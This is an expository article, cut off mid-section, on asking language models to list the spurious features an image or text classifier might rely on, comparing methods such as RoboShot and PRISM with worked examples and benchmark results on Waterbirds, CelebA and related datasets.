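# Using language models to list the spurious features a classifier might exploit

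## Spurious features and the request to list them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, or online comments into toxic and harmless. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and ordinary training rewards any rule that gets the labels right. If nearly every waterbird in the examples has water behind it, detecting water works almost as well as recognising the bird. Water is then a *spurious feature*, or cue, meaning a property of the input that correlates with a label in some data but does not make the label correct. A *core feature*, such as the shape of the bird, does make the label correct.

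Since about 2022, researchers have asked language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to name such cues in advance. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) asks, "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" and gives "water background" and "land background" as example answers. The features in the answer form a *candidate list*, and each entry is an *item*. A *class-name request* is a prompt, like this one, that contains the class names but no data.

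Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the classifier is for. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with the same bird photographs. If the goal were to sort them by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be spurious.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

The standard test case comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). They cut waterbirds and landbirds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest), which gives four groups of images. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so the two mismatched groups are small. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land, and by the count in *The Group Robustness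 is in the Details* (2024), another 184 show a landbird on water.

Suppose a classifier trained on such data meets 1,000 new photographs in the same proportions. These counts are invented:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 472 | 99.4% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 13 | 52.0% |
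| All | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

The classifier averages 96.5% accuracy but gets most waterbirds on land wrong. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, is 40%. A program that detected water and ignored the bird would average 95%, with 0% in both mismatched groups. Real gaps are about as large as the classifier's. A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds averaged 97.3%, with 60.0% in its worst group.

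Research on candidate lists also uses these datasets:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the usual task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the cue: 24% of the women in the training photographs are blond and 2% of the men.
- PACS shows seven kinds of object in four styles (photograph, painting, cartoon and sketch), and the style should not affect the label.
- VLCS pools photographs of five kinds of object from four older collections, each with its own habits of framing and scenery.
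- CivilComments holds online comments labelled toxic or not, where the mention of a demographic group, such as a religion, goes with the toxic label.
- MNLI, also written MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

The spurious cue in MNLI is negation. Crowd workers produced the data, and words such as "never" and "nobody" appear far more often in contradictions than in other pairs. About 76% of the training pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs.

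### Classifiers made from text

Many of the classifiers in this literature have had no training on the task at all. A *zero-shot classifier* assigns classes by comparing an input with text descriptions of them. The best-known basis for one is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an *embedding*, a vector that represents the image or text. To sort birds, one writes a sentence for each class ("a photo of a waterbird", "a photo of a landbird"), embeds both sentences and the photograph, and picks the class whose sentence lies closest:

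f(x) = the class c with the largest cos(image embedding of x, text embedding of c)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Adila and colleagues give a small worked example of how water can mislead this procedure too. Let **w** be a direction in the embedding space that stands for water, with land as its opposite, and let **b** be a perpendicular direction that stands for "landbird", with "waterbird" as its opposite. A photograph of a landbird over water might have the embedding 0.7**w** + 0.3**b**. The embeddings of the class sentences also contain some scenery, picked up from web captions, so "waterbird" is 0.4**w** − 0.6**b** and "landbird" is −0.4**w** + 0.6**b**. The inner product of the photograph with "waterbird" is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, and with "landbird" it is −0.10. The classifier labels the photograph "waterbird" because the water term is larger than the bird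 term.

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) measured the same lean by comparing the class sentences with sentences about scenery. "Landbird" had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, while "waterbird" had 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water.

Newer and bigger models mostly still have this problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They used ImageNet, a general recognition test with 1,000 classes; CelebA; and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the type of car correlates with both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, but only 0.48 with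 worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05, or almost none, on UrbanCars.

They also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars worst-group accuracy. Since that accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, it is safer to conclude that size does not reliably help than that it hurts. The amount of training data was a better predictor of performance on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.41.

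The problem is far from universal, but a model's ordinary accuracy does little to predict it. One model with 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet reached 86.4% in its worst UrbanCars group, while another with 83.0% on ImageNet reached only 31.2%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The study excludes proprietary models and models with more than 3.6 billion parameters.

### Three ways for an item to be true

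"Water background" can be a correct entry on a list for three different reasons, which are easy to confuse.

An association between a class and a feature may hold in what people write. For example, texts and captions about waterbirds often mention water. Language models learn from text, so a class-name request draws most directly on this kind of association. These associations can include *stereotypes*, which are widely repeated beliefs about a group or class, whether or not they hold in the data.

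A dataset may contain an *association* between a feature and a label, meaning that the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Anyone who has the data and can detect the feature can check this by counting.

A classifier *relies* on a feature when the feature changes its prediction. Counting examples in the dataset cannot establish reliance. The direct test is to change only that feature and see whether the prediction changes.

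What people write about and what a dataset contains can differ in both directions. Plenty of text puts landbirds in deserts and gardens, but the land backgrounds in Waterbirds are all bamboo or broadleaf forest, so "desert" would be a sensible but wrong guess. Conversely, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another that detected pneumonia from markers specific to each hospital's X-rays. Hardly anyone writing about horses would mention a copyright tag. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those that arise only from how someone collected the data.

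A pattern can also be associated with a label without a classifier relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) took ten text patterns associated with labels in MNLI and edited each one out of example sentence pairs while preserving the relation in meaning between the two sentences. BERT, a widely used text model, relied on nine of the patterns, and the closely related RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten in the data.

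### Why anyone wants a list

Most remedies require someone to identify the spurious cue first. Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the network to minimise its loss on whichever group is currently doing worst. With early stopping, it brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. But it needs a group label for every training image, so somebody must first decide that the background matters and then record it for each image. Delzer and Bender note that many popular correction methods need such labels for at least part of the data, and that the labels rarely exist in practice. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the domain knowledge and annotation work involved. Some methods do not need group labels. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), for example, describes how to extract from a trained network a subnetwork that relies less on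 spurious cues.

A listed feature does not have to match the true cue exactly to be useful. In a side experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the true cue, gender, with wearing lipstick and added four distractors, including eyeglasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy over the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the true cue and 37.8% with ordinary training. This is encouraging for work with imperfect lists, but it is a single experiment, and lipstick is about as close a proxy for gender as the dataset offers.

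Until recently people named the cues by hand. Chuang and colleagues are a clear example, and their method needs no images or labels, only sentences. For Waterbirds they wrote eight descriptions of scenery, among them "This is a picture of an ocean" and "This is a picture of a forest". With the embeddings of these sentences as the columns of a matrix A, they computed

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Multiplying a class sentence's embedding by P₀ removes the part that lies in the directions spanned by the scenery sentences' embeddings. A second step adjusts the matrix so that the embeddings of pairs such as "a landbird with land background" and "a landbird with water background" are close together.

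With the smaller of two CLIP models, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 39.6% to 74.0%, and average accuracy barely changed. Most of the gain came from the adjustment. P₀ alone reached only 48.1% on Waterbirds, and on CelebA it lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 61.4%. Crude removal can therefore do damage even when the cue is correctly identified, which matters when a candidate list is judged by final accuracy.

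Chuang and colleagues could write those sentences because the makers of the benchmark had planted the cue and said what it was. Someone with a new classifier has no such crib sheet. A language model is an obvious substitute, and the idea of using one as a source of background knowledge about a task goes back at least to Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*. They worked mainly with tables of data. For each column they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, its name and a short description, after a few worked examples: the size of a lump matters for diagnosing breast cancer, the patient's name does not. GPT-3 then had to answer Y or N. The score for a column was

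log p(Y) − log p(N)

and they dropped every column that scored below a threshold.

The researchers tested the filter by adding columns about breast cancer cells to an income dataset. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 85.1%, and the filter restored it to 89.5%. The test set had about 114 rows, so the difference was roughly five people. A larger experiment on census data is better evidence. GPT-3 kept 59 of 281 columns for predicting long commutes, and accuracy rose from 74% to 83% for one type of classifier and by about a point for three others.

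Choi and colleagues also warned that a badly designed prompt would amplify a language model's biases. In one of their worked examples, they told GPT-3 that birthplace is unimportant because it cannot cause breast cancer. An epidemiologist might question this, since a feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. Their request was also easier than asking for a list of candidate features, because GPT-3 only had to judge columns it was given and did not have to come up with the features itself.

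Researchers disagree about how to ask a language model for a list of spurious features, and whether to ask at all. Some think the class names are enough to prompt with, because text about the classes already describes the likely cues and asking takes almost no effort. Adila and colleagues' system, RoboShot, works this way on most of its image tasks. Others would show the language model examples from the dataset and test each item on its list against the data and the classifier before trusting it. Still others would skip the language model and search the classifier's errors or internal representations directly, which can reveal cues nobody would have thought to name. The choice among these approaches depends on whether general text describes the quirks of a particular dataset, how much the list changes with the wording of the request and the choice of model, whether its items are stereotypes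 or cues the classifier relies on, and how to tell a good list from a merely plausible one.

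## The case for asking with class names alone

The argument for class-name requests starts from how language models learn. They train by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and to do that well they have to pick up which things people mention together. Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, make the point with the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

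−log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

over every word wᵢ in the training text. This quantity is small when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. If people who write about camels keep mentioning deserts, the model lowers its loss by making "desert" likely after "camel". The objective takes no account of whether a desert is part of what makes an animal a camel. Training therefore leaves essential and accidental associations mixed together, and a question about camels and pandas tends to bring up deserts and bamboo.

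A language model's accidental associations with a class name are a defect for most purposes, but they are exactly what someone listing candidate spurious features wants. Asking for them takes a single question and works before anyone has collected an image.

The argument has a gap because the language model learned from text, while the classifier works on images. Molahasani and colleagues reply that CLIP puts text and images in the same space, so a bias in one should appear in the other. To test this, they wrote descriptions of bird species in various places and had CLIP classify the descriptions as if they were photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 33.1% on the descriptions and 38.3% on real images.

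Those two figures are similar, but they come from different groups. One of the two mismatched groups scored 33.1% on descriptions and 87.6% on images, while the other scored 41.9% and 38.3%. One of the matched groups scored 96.8% on descriptions and only 59.8% on images. So scenery misleads CLIP in both text and images, but its errors on text are a poor guide to which birds it will get wrong in images. The test also involves only CLIP, so it cannot show that a language model would have listed the right scenery.

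### RoboShot step by step

RoboShot, which Adila and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, turns a candidate list into a correction for a zero-shot classifier. It works like this:

1. Ask a language model for the spurious differences between the classes. Then ask for the true differences, which gives a second list, this time of core features.
2. Take the answers in pairs, such as "water background" and "land background" from the first list, or "short beak" and "long beak" from the second.
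3. Embed both phrases of a pair with the classifier's own text encoder g, subtract one from the other and scale the result to length 1: v = (g(s₁) − g(s₂)) / ‖g(s₁) − g(s₂)‖. Whatever the phrases have in common, such as the word "background", largely cancels, and what remains is a direction running from land to water.
4. Replace the spurious vectors with an orthogonal basis, meaning a set of perpendicular vectors that span the same space. Do the same for the core vectors, separately.
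5. For each spurious direction v, subtract from the image embedding x the part that lies along v: x ← x − (⟨x, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v. Rescale x to length 1.
6. For each core direction u, add the part that lies along u, which doubles it: x ← x + (⟨x, u⟩ / ⟨u, u⟩) u. Then classify x in the usual way.

The procedure uses no labels and no training, and the language model has done its work once the two lists exist.

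Step 4 matters a good deal when there are more than two classes. The system then compares every class with every other, and many of the resulting pairs point in nearly the same direction, so without step 4, step 6 would push the embedding the same way repeatedly. When Adila and colleagues left step 4 out, worst-group accuracy for one CLIP model fell from 86.3% to 33.0% on PACS, which has seven classes, and from 33.0% to zero on VLCS, which has five. On Waterbirds, which has two classes, leaving it out raised the figure from 54.4% to 62.5%.

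### The landbird over water

The misclassified landbird from the previous section shows what removal does. As before, **w** stands for water and **b** for landbird. The image is x = 0.7**w** + 0.3**b**, the class sentence for "waterbird" is 0.4**w** − 0.6**b**, and the one for "landbird" is −0.4**w** + 0.6**b**.

Suppose the list yields the spurious direction v = 0.9**w** + 0.1**b**. It is mostly water, with a little bird mixed in, since real phrases are never perfectly clean. Then

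⟨x, v⟩ = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

⟨v, v⟩ = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

and the part to subtract is (0.66 / 0.82) v, or about 0.805v. That leaves −0.024**w** + 0.220**b**. Nearly all of the water has gone, along with about a quarter of the bird. The score for "landbird" is now 0.14 and the score for "waterbird" −0.14, so the classifier gets the image right. (Like Adila and colleagues, this leaves out the rescaling to length 1, which changes the size of the scores but not which class wins.)

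Boosting widens the margin. With the core direction u = 0.1**w** + 0.9**b**, step 6 gives −0.001**w** + 0.434**b**, and the "landbird" score rises to 0.26.

The same formula covers the case where the list is wrong, which Adila and colleagues do not work out. Suppose the language model lists a core feature, such as beak shape, as spurious. RoboShot then removes u instead of v. Since ⟨x, u⟩ = 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34, it subtracts (0.34 / 0.82) u, or about 0.415u, which leaves 0.659**w** − 0.073**b**. The score for "waterbird" is 0.4 × 0.659 + 0.6 × 0.073 = 0.31.

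| Direction removed | Embedding afterwards | "Waterbird" score | "Landbird" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700**w** + 0.300**b** | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.9**w** + 0.1**b** (mostly water) | −0.024**w** + 0.220**b** | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1**w** + 0.9**b** (mostly bird) | 0.659**w** − 0.073**b** | 0.31 | −0.31 |

One bad item has tripled the score of the wrong class. The bird component has changed sign, so it now slightly favours "waterbird", as the water component already did. An irrelevant item would have changed nothing, because its direction would be perpendicular to both **w** and **b** and the embedding would have no component along it to subtract. A core feature on the wrong list is therefore a much greater risk for a user of RoboShot than a list with many irrelevant guesses.

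Even a correct removal can lower an image's score for the right class. A waterbird on water, 0.7**w** − 0.3**b**, has a score of 0.46 for "waterbird". Removing v cuts that to 0.24, because the water was raising the score. Adila and colleagues found the same pattern in real embeddings, where removal moved the mismatched images towards the right class and the matched images towards the wrong one. Average accuracy therefore rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

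### What the theorems promise

Two theorems give conditions under which an imperfect list still helps. They treat an embedding as a mixture of k perpendicular concepts, some harmful (spurious), some helpful (core) and the rest neutral. Let αₛ be the amount of harmful concept s in the image. The vector from the matching item contains an amount γₛ of that concept, plus random amounts of all the others, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Theorem 4.1 bounds the expected amount α′ₛ that remains after RoboShot:

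|E α′ₛ| ≤ (k − 1) |αₛ| σ² / γₛ² + Σₜ |αₛ| σ² / γₜ²

The sum runs over all the other items, spurious and core. Less of the spurious feature remains when the items point at their targets strongly and with little noise, and none remains when there is no noise.

Theorem 4.2 concerns a core concept r. If every αₛ is zero or negative, which Adila and colleagues assume to keep the formula tidy, then

E α′ᵣ ≥ (1 + γᵣ² / (γᵣ² + (k − 1) σ²)) αᵣ

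With no noise the core concept doubles, and with more noise the guaranteed gain shrinks towards nothing.

The first bound weakens as the number of concepts grows. With k = 101, γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the noise in each unwanted concept is a tenth of the signal. The first term is then 100 × 0.01 × |αₛ| = |αₛ|, so the theorem does not guarantee any reduction. For removal without boosting, a corollary in the appendix replaces this term with a smaller one, |αₛ| (k − 1) σ² / (γₛ² + (k − 1) σ²), which is half of |αₛ| in this example.

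Adila and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data with one helpful, one spurious and one neutral direction. They drew 10,000 points in four equal groups, added increasing noise to the item vectors and repeated the experiment 100 times. RoboShot worked well up to a noise level of about 10–20% of the signal. This is reassuring for three concepts, but a photograph's embedding holds far more, and the theory's bounds loosen as the number of concepts grows.

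The bigger limitation is that both theorems assume each spurious item represents a spurious concept, however imprecisely. They do not cover the last row of the table above, where the item represents the bird itself.

### RoboShot's results

The main tests used four models that match images with text: a smaller and a larger version of CLIP (ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-14); ALIGN, a similar model from Google; and AltCLIP, a CLIP model with a different text encoder. ChatGPT wrote the lists. These are the worst-group accuracies without and with RoboShot:

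| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B-32 | CLIP ViT-L-14 | ALIGN | AltCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9 → 54.4 | 27.3 → 45.2 | 50.3 → 41.0 | 35.8 → 54.8 |
| CelebA | 72.7 → 80.5 | 74.3 → 82.6 | 77.2 → 83.4 | 79.7 → 77.2 |
| PACS | 82.1 → 86.3 | 79.8 → 83.9 | 77.1 → 73.8 | 82.6 → 89.5 |
| VLCS | 20.5 → 33.0 | 4.2 → 12.6 | 33.0 → 39.8 | 24.7 → 25.0 |

On a fifth dataset, of chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, a medical version of CLIP went from 28.9% to 41.6%. That brings the total to 14 rises and three falls, and the method requires only a couple of questions. For comparison, Adila and colleagues also tried writing the true backgrounds into the class sentences, as in "waterbird with land background". On Waterbirds, this brought the smaller CLIP model to 43.5% but pushed the larger one down to 10.4%, so knowing the cue is evidently not enough without a good way to use it.

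The abstract reports an average improvement in worst-group accuracy of 15.98% over nine datasets. The plain average of the 25 differences in the results, image and text together, is 6.4 percentage points, so the abstract's figure must use a different kind of average. The change in average accuracy also varies. On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose slightly for the smaller CLIP model but fell from 88.7% to 79.9% for the larger one and from 90.1% to 78.5% for AltCLIP.

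RoboShot's text results are weak evidence for asking with class names alone, because the largest gains came on datasets where no language model named the cues. With BERT embeddings, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to 42.3% on CivilComments and from zero to 14.0% on HateXplain, another collection of hateful and harmless posts. For both datasets, the cues were demographic groups that Adila and colleagues took from the datasets' own annotations. ChatGPT did list the cues for the other two text tasks, sorting Amazon reviews into good and bad and telling whether a text is about a man or a woman, but the gains there ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points.

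A good score for RoboShot doesn't always mean that its list of spurious features is good, because RoboShot also uses a list of core features. For the smaller CLIP model on Waterbirds, most of the gain came from the spurious features. Removing them alone gave 50.4% and boosting core features alone gave 30.2%, against 54.4% for both. On VLCS, boosting core features alone raised the score from 20.5% to 29.5%, while removing spurious features alone raised it to only 22.7%.

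The method failed with ALIGN on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.9%, which is about chance. Adila and colleagues examined the vectors and found that the spurious and core items were indistinguishable in ALIGN's text space. Removing the spurious items therefore removed the core ones too, and the image embeddings collapsed together. Boosting alone, which removes nothing, raised worst-group accuracy to 56.4%.

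An item can be correct as English and still be the wrong item once the text encoder has turned it into a vector. A user could spot this problem without any data, since the overlap between the two sets of vectors depends only on text.

Adila and colleagues also tested an extension for users who have some images. It uses unlabelled images to train a projection that reduces the spurious directions and strengthens the core ones, and 100 labelled images to choose the best version. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.0% to 37.4% on VLCS and from 80.5% to 83.8% on CelebA, but fell from 54.5% to 53.6% on Waterbirds.

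### PRISM

PRISM, the system of Molahasani and colleagues, also starts with class names, but has the language model write more than a list of spurious attributes. The model then writes scene descriptions with interchangeable slots for the class and the attribute. Filling the slots in every combination gives descriptions of both camels and pandas in deserts and among bamboo. This makes it easy to describe rare combinations, which are hard to find in photographs.

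These sentences then train a projection P, a linear map that the system applies to both image and text embeddings. Write T(a, y) for a description of class y with attribute a, and s for the similarity of two descriptions after projection. Up to constant factors, the loss is

L = Σ [1 − s(T(a, y), T(a′, y))] + Σ max(0, s(T(a, y), T(a, y′)) − m)

The first sum covers pairs with the same class and different attributes, such as "a landbird on land" and "a landbird on water", and falls as the two move closer together. The second covers pairs with the same attribute and different classes, such as "a landbird on water" and "a waterbird on water", and penalises them only when their similarity exceeds the margin m. With m = 0.6, a pair in the second sum adds 0.3 to the loss if its similarity is 0.9 and nothing if its similarity is 0.5.

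RoboShot's removal step subtracts a direction, which removes everything along it, including information about the bird. The important difference in PRISM is the second sum in its loss, which penalizes making two classes hard to tell apart. In principle, an imprecise item on the list should therefore do less damage.

PRISM-mini is a simpler version of PRISM that needs no training. It uses the projection formula of Chuang and colleagues, but the columns of the matrix A are embeddings of the items on a language model's list instead of embeddings of hand-written sentences about scenery.

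The comparison with RoboShot used the larger CLIP model. "Hand-written" uses the same formula with sentences written by Chuang and colleagues, and "hand-written, adjusted" adds their second step.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.4% | 89.3% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| Hand-written | 45.3% | 86.4% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
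| Hand-written, adjusted | 68.8% | 84.5% | 76.1% | 86.2% |
| RoboShot | 45.2% | 79.2% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5% | 92.6% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| PRISM | 84.2% | 93.6% | 84.0% | 86.9% |

PRISM's 84.2% on Waterbirds is within two points of what Sagawa and colleagues reached by training a network with a group label for every image. PRISM-mini also beats the hand-written sentences by 24 points on Waterbirds, although both use the same formula. PRISM-mini projects the images as well as the class sentences, but with this kind of projection that doesn't change the inner products. The gap must therefore come from the difference in sentences or from details such as rescaling. If the sentences explain it, a language model that saw only two class names wrote a better list than people who already knew the spurious feature.

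On a smaller and older CLIP model, PRISM reached 70.2% on Waterbirds, behind the 74.0% of the adjusted hand-written sentences, and PRISM-mini lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 75.8% to 70.3%. Molahasani and colleagues suggest that a weaker model entangles bird and background more. "Data-free" also needs some qualification, because finding the best settings requires labelled images. They found that m = 0.6 gave the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets and that the number of scene descriptions had an optimum too. A user with a new task and no data would have to reuse these settings without knowing whether they suit the task.

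### Retests in 2026

In October 2026, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues published an independent comparison in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*. They reran all three systems on the larger CLIP model, tuning each one and reporting its best configuration. They had some interest in the outcome, because they have a rival method that uses no language model.

Besides Waterbirds and UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues used two datasets with one cue each. BFFHQ contains faces to classify by age, with a demographic cue. BAR contains six kinds of action, and the cue is the place where each usually happens. They ran every test twice, once as zero-shot classification and once with a linear classifier trained on the corrected embeddings. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the trained rows, 0.5% of the BFFHQ training images and 1% of the BAR images break the spurious pattern.

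| Test | No correction | RoboShot | PRISM-mini | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, zero-shot | 39.6% | 41.9% | 53.4% | 67.9% |
| BFFHQ, zero-shot | 37.6% | 2.8% | 39.2% | 87.6% |
| BAR, zero-shot | 74.7% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 76.1% |
| UrbanCars, zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Waterbirds, trained | 73.7% | 63.6% | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| BFFHQ, trained | 78.0% | 56.0% | 57.2% | 83.2% |
| BAR, trained | 70.4% | 54.9% | 57.8% | 81.7% |
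| UrbanCars, trained | 38.7% | 8.1% | 11.3% | 3.2% |

The zero-shot rows are the fair test of a method meant to work without data, and in them PRISM never did worse than no correction. On BFFHQ it gained 50 points to reach 87.6%. An uncorrected classifier trained on labelled faces scored 78.0%, and it matched PRISM only when 2% of the training images broke the pattern. This is about the best evidence there is for asking with class names alone. PRISM also gained on Waterbirds, although its 67.9% is far below the 84.2% in the original paper.

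RoboShot's average accuracy on BAR fell from 96.5% to 24.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the small changes that Adila and colleagues saw on PACS, another task with several classes. Boosting may have failed in the way it does without the orthogonal basis, or the rerun may have differed in some other detail. Either way, RoboShot does not seem safe to apply to a new dataset without checking.

The case for asking with class names alone is much weaker once labels are available. A linear classifier trained on the unmodified embeddings beat all three systems on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, by a very large margin on UrbanCars.

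Mertia and colleagues blame the UrbanCars result partly on the lists. They argue that a language model can guess that certain cars go with certain backgrounds, but can't guess the second cue, because it is an object that the dataset's makers pasted in and no text records that. But the pasted objects include traffic lights for urban cars and cows for country cars, which general text would suggest, and this weakens their argument. The class names also reveal the background, so Sarridis and colleagues kept "urban" and "country" out of their UrbanCars prompts and used words such as "sedan" and "pickup" instead.

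Their next, more informative experiment replaced the language model's list with expert-written prompts that named both true cues. Zero-shot PRISM rose from 1.6% to 30.7%, so the list had been a large part of the problem. With a trained classifier, it rose from 3.2% to 17.7%, less than half of the 38.7% for no correction, so even a perfect list would not have fixed these methods.

They offer two explanations. The first is that the directions for background and object overlap (cosine similarity 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to exploit. But PRISM-mini removes everything the listed directions span, however much they overlap, and it too stayed below the uncorrected classifier, at 21.0%. The second explanation, that removing several directions at once also removes information about the class, fits this result better.

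### Lists that only have to diagnose

Much of the trouble so far comes from steps after the language model is asked for a list. A user who wants to know a classifier's weaknesses, but not edit its embeddings, can avoid that trouble. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) study chatbots that accept images. They gave GPT-4 the name of an object, asked what else commonly appears in pictures of it and collected 32 candidates. They then filtered out parts of the object, such as a laptop's screen, and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.

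An object detector scored a large set of images for each surviving item, and the researchers compared the chatbot's answers on the highest- and lowest-scoring images. If the chatbot recognises a fire hydrant more often when a road is in view, the road is a likely cue. The same comparison on images without a hydrant shows whether a road makes the chatbot falsely report one.

Class names alone were enough to find large effects. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the strongest cue present and 67.6% without it. It reported absent objects in 11.2% of pictures with the cue and 1.4% without. Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, did better but was still affected. It recognised objects 96.9% of the time with the cue and 86.4% without, and reported absent objects in 6.8% of pictures with the cue and 0.3% without.

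These gaps somewhat overstate how well the lists work, because the researchers kept only the item with the largest gap for each object, and the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be too large. They did compare the results with a random baseline and found the signal statistically significant. A harder problem is that pictures with and without a road also differ in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence that a classifier relies on the road than changing only the road would. Still, the results are persuasive evidence that class names can lead to cues worth knowing about. An earlier approach, in which people inspected the features of a neural network, had found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes.

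The lists were much less useful for reducing reliance on spurious features. When Hosseini and colleagues put GPT-4's list into the prompt as a warning, the gaps between performance with and without the cue remained. One chatbot, Llama-3.2, became worse at recognising objects in both cases, falling from 95.1% to 73.3% with the cue and from 84.7% to 63.2% without it.

Some recent systems in this area use a language model without asking it to list spurious features from class names alone. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses sentences from GPT-4 about forests, mountains, lakes and rivers, but only as different wordings for land and water, which were already known to be the cue in Waterbirds. Good results with these sentences are therefore not evidence that a language model can find a cue.

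### When the language model knows nothing about the task

A reviewer of the RoboShot paper raised the obvious objection by asking about situations in which language models fail. The researchers distinguished two cases. A language model may lack information about how CLIP goes wrong, which they considered harmless because RoboShot's questions are about birds, not CLIP. Or it may lack useful information about the task itself, in which case they conceded that the method cannot directly improve anything.

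They did suggest asking the language model which other tasks resemble the unfamiliar one, and borrowing the spurious features from those. For example, if it could list no spurious features for telling waterbirds from landbirds, it might give telling mammals from lizards as a similar task. The background is irrelevant there too, so "background" would carry over. This is ingenious, but they gave no experiment to support it, and a language model that has learned nothing about a task is unlikely to identify similar ones reliably. The method also wouldn't find a cue like the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

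Adila and colleagues seem to have seen a need for more than class names. Their conference poster lists plans to get better answers through in-context learning, which means putting examples in the prompt, and retrieval, which means looking up relevant documents first.

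## The case for showing the model examples and testing each item

Some researchers argue that a language model should see examples from the dataset, not just class names, before it proposes spurious features. They treat the resulting list as a set of hypotheses and want every item tested before anyone acts on it. This requires checking the data to confirm that a feature is associated with a class, and testing the classifier to confirm that it relies on that feature.

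Showing the model examples helps it find cues that nobody writes about, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Testing each item then catches those that sound right but are wrong.

Even very strong models report many problems that fail testing. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. But of the 1,089 problems it reported that could be checked, 60% failed a test on the model concerned. Most of the failed reports described effects that were real but small, though the researchers could not find 15% of the reported problems in the model at all.

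GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. Only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. When Liu and Yang first discarded the relationships that failed in the training data, 33% of the remaining 103 held, three times the original share. But this test also discarded half of the 68 relationships that held among the later patients.

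### Rules that a computer can run

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, applies this approach to text classifiers more thoroughly than most. For MNLI, they took 5,000 sentence pairs from the training data, balanced across the three labels, and showed them to GPT-4o in batches of 40 with the labels removed. They asked it to propose surface patterns that recur in the examples but that the task does not require. Hiding the labels matters because the later tests use the same 5,000 pairs, and a model that saw the labels could propose patterns that match them only by chance.

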